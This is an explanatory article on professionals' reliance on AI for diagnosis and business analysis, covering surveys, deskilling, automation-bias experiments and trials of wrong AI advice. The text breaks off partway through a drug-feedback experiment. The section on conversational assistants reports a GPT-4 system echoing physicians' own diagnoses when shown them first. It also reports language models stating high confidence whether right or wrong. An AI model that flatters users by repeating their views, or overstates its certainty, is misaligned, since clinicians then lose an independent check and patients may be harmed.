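# Dependence on AI for diagnosis and business analysis: over-reliance, loss of skill, measurement and governance

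## What are AI analyst systems, and what counts as depending on one?

An AI analyst system is software that interprets data for a professional and returns a finding, diagnosis, forecast or recommendation. Radiologists use it to find tumours on scans, ward staff to identify patients who are getting worse, and managers to query sales figures or draft market research. The professional normally keeps the final decision. How well this works depends on both the software and how years of using it affect people. Professionals may accept wrong advice or lose skills, and trainees may never acquire those skills.

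### The kinds of system

Image readers search scans, X-rays and microscope slides for signs of disease. At Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, software goes through pathology cases overnight, and the pathologist Zhang Zhihan says in City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI* that the initial review the next morning now takes one or two minutes. Video readers do the same with moving images. During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, as the doctor moves the camera. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes one such system that Polish specialists had on some days but not others.

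A risk score turns a patient's record (pulse, blood tests, age and so on) into a number or an alarm. Typically, software tracks a ward patient's readings and alerts staff when the patient is likely to deteriorate. *AI in practice* (2026), a survey report from the Dutch medical equipment maker Philips, includes this among the everyday uses of AI.

Conversational assistants answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. One example is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The American clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries over that time. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment,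 and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

Business AI tools do several jobs. Microsoft's Copilot in Power BI answers typed questions about a company's data with a chart or a written summary. Forecasting software predicts demand or revenue from past figures. OpenAI's deep research, added to ChatGPT in February 2025, searches the web and writes a report with references. Mistakes in business analysis can take longer to discover than mistakes in diagnosis. A biopsy can show within days whether a spot marked by an AI system was cancer, but it may take a year to learn that a sales forecast was wrong, and a strategy report may never be put to a clear test.

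### How many clinicians use them

Estimates of how many clinicians use AI in 2026 range from about half to about four-fifths, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions asked. The highest, 81%, is the headline figure in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 US physicians answered at least in part in January and February. It combines the 72% who picked at least one use from a list of 17 with the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72% is the better estimate of use.

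The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States between 11 and 14 March for the *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference products to hospitals. It found that 74% of the doctors used generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) at work at least once a week, up from 38% a year earlier, as did 70% of the nurses, up from 46%. Use appears to be lower worldwide. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), a survey of over 2,700 clinicians by the publisher Elsevier, found that 49% use AI for work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*.

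Clinicians mostly use AI for tasks other than diagnosis. Among physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association, the most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A Philips survey of 2,011 health professionals in ten countries, conducted between February and April 2026, found more diagnostic use, with 32% having AI suggest diagnoses from symptoms and roughly a quarter using it to help analyse X-rays or scans. All these figures are self-reported. They suggest that a growing minority of clinicians use AI in the way most likely to erode diagnostic skill.

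Hospitals may also not know about all the AI tools their staff use, which would make it hard to plan for losing one. In the Philips survey, 64% of professionals said they turn to their own AI tools when those at work do not meet their needs.

### How many fear losing skill

Articles about the subject often quote figures of 77% for physicians, 70% for nurses and 74% for clinicians. All three come from the Wolters Kluwer report, though they look like results from rival surveys. The 74% figure combines the doctors and nurses. Other surveys, which asked different questions, got different results.

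| Survey | Respondents | Question | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 203 doctors and 152 nurses, US | "How concerned are you about deskilling?" | Doctors 77%, nurses 70%, both together 74% |
| American Medical Association | 1,163 physicians, US | How concerned are you that AI tools will lead to loss of skills in trainees, colleagues or yourself? | For trainees 70%, for themselves 28% |
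| Philips | 2,011 health professionals, ten countries | Worry about losing clinical skills through over-reliance on AI | 44% |

The Wolters Kluwer numbers should be read with some caution. The report prints the question without the answer scale, so readers cannot tell how mild a concern counts towards the 77%. The samples are so small that the seven-point gap between doctors and nurses could easily be chance. The question also does not specify whose skills are at stake. Lenharo's article presents the result as professionals worrying about losing their own skills, which is a narrower claim than the printed question supports. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) defined deskilling as an increasing over-reliance that reduces clinicians' skills and their ability to spot poor recommendations, which treats a habit and its possible result as the same thing.

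In an American Medical Association survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about loss of skill among medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), but only 28% said the same about their own skills. The often-quoted figure of 88% includes physicians who were only mildly concerned. Concern about their own skills was more common among physicians with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than thirty (21%). Older physicians may be right that long-practised skills last, or people may judge others' weaknesses more readily than their own. The survey measured concern, so it can't show whether either explanation is right or how much skill anyone has lost.

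### The terms, applied to one scan

A radiologist might read chest scans for lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. Her software draws a box around each spot it classes as suspicious.

If the boxes influence what she decides, she is relying on the software. Reliance in this sense may be wise or unwise. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, which can lead to two kinds of error. If the software boxes an old scar and she orders a biopsy that she would not have ordered on her own reading, she makes a commission error, a wrong action taken because the system advised it. If a real nodule has no box and she passes over it for that reason, she makes an omission error, which means missing something because the system did not flag it. Under-reliance means rejecting the system's advice when it is right, as when the software boxes a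 real cancer and she dismisses the box as another false alarm.

Two further terms describe the habits behind such errors. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely than its failures warrant. For example, after a few hundred accurate scans, she barely looks at the unmarked parts of the lung. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. She may look straight at the scar, notice features that speak against cancer, and still defer to the box. The two overlap in practice, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single missed nodule which one caused the error.

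The remaining terms concern what happens to people over months and years. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as regression through disuse and never-skilling as the failure to acquire a competency that should have formed. The radiologist has been deskilled if, after five years of using the boxes, she misses nodules on a day without the software that she would once have found. The resident at the next desk, who has never read a scan without boxes and cannot search a lung systematically, is a case of never-skilling. The paper also defines mis-skilling as acquiring a flawed competency that passes for real learning. For example, the resident might notice that the software never boxes a certain kind of faint, hazy spot and conclude that such spots are harmless.

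A person or organisation depends on an AI system when they can no longer do a task to the required standard without it. Dependence is a lasting condition, and it can exist even if the system has never given a wrong answer. It shows in unassisted performance, which is how well the person does the task with the system switched off. Over-reliance, by contrast, happens in a particular case, such as reading one scan, so a doctor can over-rely on the software the first morning she uses it, before any of her skill has faded.

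The phrase "to the required standard" matters too, because the standard can rise while skill stays the same. Zhang's department at Ruijin used to take seven to ten working days to produce a surgical pathology report and now takes about three or four. If surgeons start planning operations around the faster reports, the department will depend on its software even if its pathologists read slides as well as before.

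### Reliance can be right

Over-reliance is easy to identify once the biopsy result is in. When the radiologist makes her decision, she does not know whether the software is right, and even a sensible policy will sometimes lead her wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 scans, the software classifies 95 correctly and she, working alone, classifies 85 correctly. If she always follows the software, she makes five errors, each of which counts as over-reliance, compared with fifteen errors if she works alone. Judged by the number of errors, always following the software is the better of these two policies, although it guarantees some over-reliance.

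To do better than 95, she has to correct more of the software's five errors than she introduces by overriding it when it is right. That takes her own judgement. Following the software can therefore be reasonable today even if years of doing so would wear down that judgement.

In the Philips survey, 39% of clinicians said AI had helped them catch or avert a possible medical error at least three times in the previous three months. These are self-reports, and the survey's sponsor sells such systems, but a count of the harms from following AI would be one-sided if it left out the errors AI prevents.

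### When dependence matters

Dependence on a system matters when the system makes errors, when it may be unavailable, or when someone needs the human skill to check its output. Few people regret losing mental arithmetic to calculators, because a calculator practically never gets a sum wrong, every phone has one, and a rough sense of the right answer is enough to catch a mistyped digit.

Surgery offers a parallel to the calculator story. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports conference remarks by Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, an American hospital group. He used to worry that younger surgeons, who had learned keyhole and robotic surgery, would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology had advanced so far that many of those complications no longer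 required open surgery. His experience is a good reason not to regret every lost skill. But it turned out well because better tools meant surgeons seldom needed the old method, and nobody could have counted on that when the skill began to fade. Some complications may still require open surgery, since Chehade said only that many no longer did.

Losing software can do damage even if the software makes no mistakes. Lenharo recounts a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used an automated accounting program without AI for more than a decade. When they lost the program, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is dependence in the strict sense. Some people in hospitals already have a sense of it. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the conference in Tanner's report that "when the AI is not there,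 everybody is uncomfortable". Discomfort is weaker evidence than failure, because a doctor may feel uneasy and still read the scan correctly.

The calculator comparison fits worst when it comes to checking. In the Philips survey, 86% of clinicians said that all AI outputs require human oversight, but that only works if the human is able to provide it. When the software draws a box on a chest scan, a radiologist can check it fairly quickly because she only has to look at the spot inside. If there are no boxes, she has to search both lungs from top to bottom, which is the task the software was meant to take over. The skill she needs to catch an omission error is therefore the one she is least likely to have practised.

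Written answers are easier to check, because a clinician can compare a drug dose with a reference work. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% said they verify what AI tells them, largely in trusted databases or by following the citations. But reading a source critically takes some knowledge of the field. Anupam Jena, the corresponding author on the OpenEvidence study, told Harvard Medical School that physicians often use the assistant in areas where they have no specific expertise. A good answer helps them most in those areas, but they are also least able to tell when an answer is bad.

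## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Clinicians who could catch a system's errors still have to look for them, and people look less once a system has been right for a while. Psychologists described this in industrial plants and cockpits decades before software read medical scans. They explain it partly by the tendency of attention to drift away from anything that seldom changes. Checking an accurate system also takes a lot of time for each error found, so some of the neglect is sensible.

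### The operator left to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account, based on the people who run automated industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

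Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 that found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not closely monitor equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a radiologist who has to tick a box confirming that she reviewed the software's output can do so without thinking about the output.

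Even an alert operator may be unable to judge what he sees. The computer weighs more variables than he can, and does so faster, so he cannot follow its working as it happens and can only check whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that same judgement should overrule it. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Checking is easier in medicine in one respect, because a pathologist can usually go back to the slide and take her time.

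Taking over is even harder than monitoring, because it requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced again. She suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

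Her paper argued from other people's studies and examples from industry. Measuring how quickly people stop checking, and how much they then miss, required laboratory experiments.

### Two laboratory experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

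After about 20 minutes, people using a system whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at spotting its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. This does not prove that a more accurate system gets less scrutiny, because the comparison was between steady and changing reliability. But it suggests that people relax when a system keeps behaving the same way, as a system that is nearly always right will usually appear to do.

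When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only monitoring, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They had been able to see the failures all along, but had given their attention to the other tasks. A hospital that tests its radiologists' checking in a quiet room, with no phone or queue of scans, will therefore probably get a better result than it would on an ordinary afternoon.

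The second experiment measured the two kinds of error defined earlier, omission and commission. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced each event and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

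The aid was right on 88 events. On six others it gave no alert, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 among students who had only the instruments. On another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the correct instrument readings on the same screen. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The trade magazine Aviation Today, in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), took the result as a reason for alarm about cockpit design, though students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If both effects stayed in proportion, the aid would do more harm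 than good once it was wrong on more than about a fifth of the events, although people might well trust such a poor aid less.

On average, the students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Doubting a system in general evidently does not make people check it in a particular case. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). But they answered that question after the flights, so some may only have been describing what they had just done.

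Students flying for course credit have less reason to be careful than a pilot or a surgeon. Working in pairs did not reduce errors. In a follow-up with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, the average was 1.85 omission errors out of six, regardless of the experimental condition.

### Looking without taking in

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Complacent people attend to other tasks, while people with automation bias look at the evidence but give it too little thought because the software has already supplied a conclusion. Either way, a radiologist has no independent reading of the scan to compare with the software's.

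Skipping checks can become a self-sustaining habit. It saves time immediately, and if the system was right, nothing bad follows. With a system that is right 99 times in 100, a person who never checks gets this small reward almost every time. An error she misses may come to light months later or never, so she learns little from it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The claim about training and instructions is a strong one, and later attempts at remedies test it better than the experiments available in 2010.

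Inattention does not explain every missed error. Alberdi et al. (2009), writing about alerting systems, argued that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe what went wrong and lead to the wrong remedy. A radiologist may search the whole lung conscientiously and still overlook a faint nodule that the software also failed to mark, perhaps because the same features make it hard for both to detect. Telling her to rely less on the software would not help her find it. This explanation is unlikely for Skitka's experiment, because students without the aid missed almost none of the same events. A hospital reviewing one missed cancer has no such comparison group, so it cannot test the explanation this way.

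### The price of a check

How much checking is worth doing depends partly on how long it takes to catch each error. A hypothetical department handles 200 cases a week with an AI system that errs in 1% of them, or about two a week. Checking a case takes 4 minutes, and checks catch 60% of the errors. Checking every case therefore takes more than 13 hours a week and catches an average of 1.2 errors, which is about 11 hours of work for each error caught.

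The time spent per error caught is the length of a check divided by the product of the error rate and the share of errors that checks catch. If the error rate falls to a tenth and the other numbers stay the same, catching each error takes ten times as much checking time.

| System's error rate | Errors a week | Caught if staff check every case | Still missed | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
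| 10% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 67 minutes |
| 1% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 11 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 111 hours |

The person doing the checks gets bored as errors become rarer. At a 10% error rate, she finds an error about once in every 17 checks, which is often enough to keep her interested. At 1%, she finds one about once in every 167, so she can check for most of a week and find nothing.

Checking less can be the right decision. The 1% system with no checks at all lets through two errors a week, while the 10% system lets through eight even when staff check every case. Staff might also do more good by spending the 11 hours on other work, such as seeing patients. A full check is worthwhile when a missed error does more harm than that other work would prevent. A missed lung cancer plausibly does that much harm, but a product filed under the wrong heading in a sales report does not.

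Staff can also check only the difficult cases, provided they can tell which those are. Suppose that half of the errors fall in 20 difficult cases, such as scans from patients with scarred lungs. Checking only those takes 80 minutes and catches 0.6 errors a week, or a little over two hours of checking per error caught.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is known and steady, and that checkers stay good at checking. A department that stops checking loses one of its main ways of noticing that the error rate has risen from 1% to 5%. If lack of practice halves the share of errors that checkers catch, from 60% to 30%, the checking time per error caught doubles to about 22 hours, and checking looks even less worthwhile. Cutting back may therefore be correct on this month's numbers and still help create a situation in which nobody is able to check. The calculation also leaves out a disadvantage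 of checking, which is that checkers sometimes overturn correct answers.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation has had longer than medicine to learn how monitoring automation affects skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. In one condition, the pilots flew by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows where to steer. In the hardest condition, they had only the raw instrument readings. The researchers recorded how often the pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

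*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They did worse at thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Stephen Casner, the NASA psychologist who led the study, told Inside Science that a pilot has to build a picture of where the aircraft is and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". His team suggested that pilots may retain these thinking skills if they keep actively following the flight while the automation flies the aircraft.

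Much of diagnosis resembles the part of flying that weakened. A doctor builds a picture of the patient from scattered findings and revises it as results come in, and a system that delivers a finished list of diagnoses takes over that work. Steering a camera through the bowel is more like handling the aircraft. If the parallel holds, a doctor's manual skills should last longer than her judgement, and colleagues who watch her work might not notice that her judgement has declined.

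The comparison between pilots and doctors is weaker in other respects. A pilot who drifts off course can find out within minutes from instruments she has good reason to trust, but a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, so she has fewer chances to notice that she is getting worse. A pilot also monitors one continuous process for hours, as in the vigilance experiments, while a radiologist has to make a new decision on each scan. That should help her concentrate, at least early in her list of scans.

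Casner's study has limits even as evidence about pilots. It tested only sixteen, and a simulator session cannot show how well they navigated before they had automation. The pilots had also first learned to fly by hand, so we can't infer from their well-preserved control skills what happens to a trainee who has the software from the first day.

### What conversation adds

The aids in these experiments gave short messages, whereas a conversational assistant replies in paragraphs and responds to what the user has told it. Four features of such replies could lead users to trust them more than is warranted, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

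An AI assistant gives reasons with its answer, and the reasons tend to read well whether or not the answer is right. A doctor who finds them convincing may feel she has checked the diagnosis, when she has only read more output from the same source. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American physicians written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4, which commented on the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Of the 43 who wrote down their own answers before seeing the system's, 14 asked it nothing further, and all 14 still changed their answers. Nearly all the participants said seeing its recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. Many of the changes were improvements, so the trial shows reliance but not necessarily over-reliance. No group saw answers without reasons,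 so the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from the reasons.

A confident tone also hides which answers need checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this. In a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, language models that had to state their confidence mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, whether they were right or wrong. Those models are now old, but Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common ways of training and testing models reward guessing confidently over admitting ignorance, which would give newer models the same tendency. Staff in the invented department above saved time by checking only the difficult cases, but an assistant's tone cannot help them find those cases if it sounds equally sure of everything.

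The user's own trust matters as well. Margondai and colleagues also describe a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which 319 knowledge workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. This is a correlation in self-reports, so it may partly reflect people trusting the AI most on tasks that needed little thought.

The third feature is agreement with the user, which Everett's trial measured directly. The system was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in one arm it had already been given the physician's answers. The researchers took 58 cases, half from each arm, and counted how often the system's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. This happened in 48% of cases (about 14 of 29) when the system had the physician's answers first, and in 3% (about 1 of 29) when it produced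 its list first.

Agreement between two doctors is reassuring because each could have disagreed. If the second has read the first one's notes and tends to repeat them, their agreement is much weaker evidence. A physician who types in her three suspicions and gets them back in a well-argued list may reasonably feel that someone has confirmed them, and see no need to look further. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, the sample was small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of the effect may well differ in current assistants. But the gap is too large to be explained by chance, and it appeared even though the system had been instructed to give an independent view.

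Finally, an assistant's errors can look just like its correct answers. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, so that the operator would know when to step in, but an invented drug interaction has the same grammar and layout as a real one. Margondai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "Potemkin understanding", in which models pass tests on a concept and then fail to apply it. A medical student's clear explanation of a disease is fair evidence that she would recognise a straightforward case, but the same inference is less safe with a language model. A user who tests the assistant with a few textbook questions may therefore trust it too much.

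Errors of this kind also take longer to check for. Skitka's students could expose a false instruction by glancing at a gauge, but a doctor checking a paragraph of clinical reasoning may have to look up several claims and notice what the paragraph leaves out. With invented numbers again, if each check takes 10 minutes and catches 30% of errors, then at an error rate of 1% the doctor spends about 56 hours checking for each error caught, five times as long as in the first example.

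## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from an AI?

How often clinicians follow wrong advice from an AI varies widely between studies. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists misjudged about four out of five mammograms when the software's suggestion was wrong. In another, false alarms did not change how often very experienced readers called a brain scan normal. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers insert the errors deliberately, because a good system makes too few for a short study to measure. Clinicians given wrong advice also look much worse when compared with clinicians given right advice than with those given none, and several of these experiments had no group that received none.

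### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A simulated AI system, presented as real, suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first 10, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

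| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a department would have seen little difference between them until the system erred. The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from RSNA, a society of radiologists. They still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, which can lead to needless tests.

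The fall from 80% to 20% is hard to interpret because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. It combines the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm done by wrong ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% correctly on her own, for example, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. Some of her wrong ratings may also have been her own mistakes. For this reason, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later study of breast-imaging trainees, counts automation bias only when the trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

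Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without AI. They showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases in which the researchers had deliberately made the AI's output wrong. The least experienced were again the most susceptible.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how an AI's false alarms affect people reading scans of the brain's arteries. Nine readers checked 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI. In the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers did so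 19 times either way.

More experienced clinicians were less influenced by wrong AI advice in all three studies, but only the most experienced aneurysm readers seem to have been unaffected. One possible reason is that an expert can dismiss an aneurysm marker after inspecting one spot, whereas checking a BI-RADS category means judging the whole mammogram again. However, the aneurysm study had only 30 readings in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect on the experts.

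### Cancers the software did not mark

An AI system can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they judged the same cases with Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many of Lunit's real mistakes. Lunit missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms in 14 cases without cancer.

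On the 14 cancers that Lunit missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. These misses are omission errors, and the comparison is more informative than the one in Dratsch's experiment because the same people also read the same cases unaided. The readers had little previous experience of working with AI (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*), so months of growing used to a reliable system cannot explain why they missed so much.

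When the AI raised a false alarm, however, readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21%. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, took this to mean that experienced readers judge the software's false alarms well but are misled when it fails to mark a cancer.

The order of the two rounds allows another explanation. Everyone read without AI first, and no group read twice without it. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as happened on these two sets of cases. The software may have caused that reluctance, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of a second reading.

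The eye-tracking results are inconclusive. On the cancers that Lunit missed, readers' eyes paused on a spot 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Median reading times ranged from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Over those times, readers would make about one fewer pause per case with AI. That seems small next to a 32-point fall in detection, although an average cannot show whether the missing pause would have landed on the tumour.

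### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how much errors matter when the advice comes from a conversational assistant. Their randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, included 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to word requests and how to evaluate the answers critically.

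Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases (vignettes). They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

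Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because they cover all six cases and only three came with flawed advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it must have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases to average 76.1% overall. The errors would then have kept physicians from the right diagnosis in just under three in ten of the flawed cases. The true figure could be somewhat different, since a physician who spots one error may also start to doubt sound advice.

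The trial shows that, even after 20 hours of training, these physicians could be misled by an assistant they were free to ignore. It does not show that the training failed. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that everyone had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial's research group has since tested behavioural nudges against the problem in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

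The trial also does not show that physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because it had no group working without AI. Unaided physicians might have scored above or below 73.3%. In the second group, good advice on three cases may have made up for bad advice on the other three.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the trial's conclusion, arguing that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If a respected colleague had suggested the same flawed diagnoses, the physicians' scores might have fallen just as far. Before the first physician took part, the trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), stated the aim of measuring automation bias. But to show that the physicians deferred to the AI because it was an AI, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same errors from a human.

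Gaube and colleagues made that comparison in an earlier experiment in 2021. They gave physicians incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection, but the experiment predates conversational assistants, and physicians may respond differently to a fluent written argument.

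Labelling advice as an AI's can still affect how physicians respond to it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. They gave higher ratings to the advice labelled as the AI's, and were most accurate when that advice came with marks on the X-ray. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether people also follow an AI's mistakes more readily than a person's.

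The objection therefore weakens the claim that the trial measured a tendency to defer to machines more than to people. The main finding still holds, because participants were randomly assigned to receive flawed advice, and the errors in that advice are the best explanation for the lower scores. Those errors would matter to patients even if a colleague's errors were equally persuasive.

The harm from bad advice depends on how often doctors receive advice as well as how often it is wrong. A doctor might ask a colleague about one difficult patient a week, whereas an AI assistant can comment on every patient she sees. If she is equally likely to accept a mistake from either, an assistant that errs less often than her colleague could be the safer adviser for any one patient and still mislead her more often over a year.

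### Patients who contradicted the AI

Doctors sometimes learn how a patient fared, which should help them notice when a system gives bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians this kind of feedback in two online experiments (105 in the first, 118 in the second). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

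The classification did not help predict who would recover. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

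| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug worked | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug worked | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug did nothing | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug did nothing | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the physicians estimated its effectiveness almost perfectly for patients labelled low-sensitivity and overestimated it for the others. Yet they withheld it from 44% of the low-sensitivity patients, who would have benefited as much as the others. Withholding it from some patients is defensible, since a doctor has to leave some untreated to learn whether a drug works.

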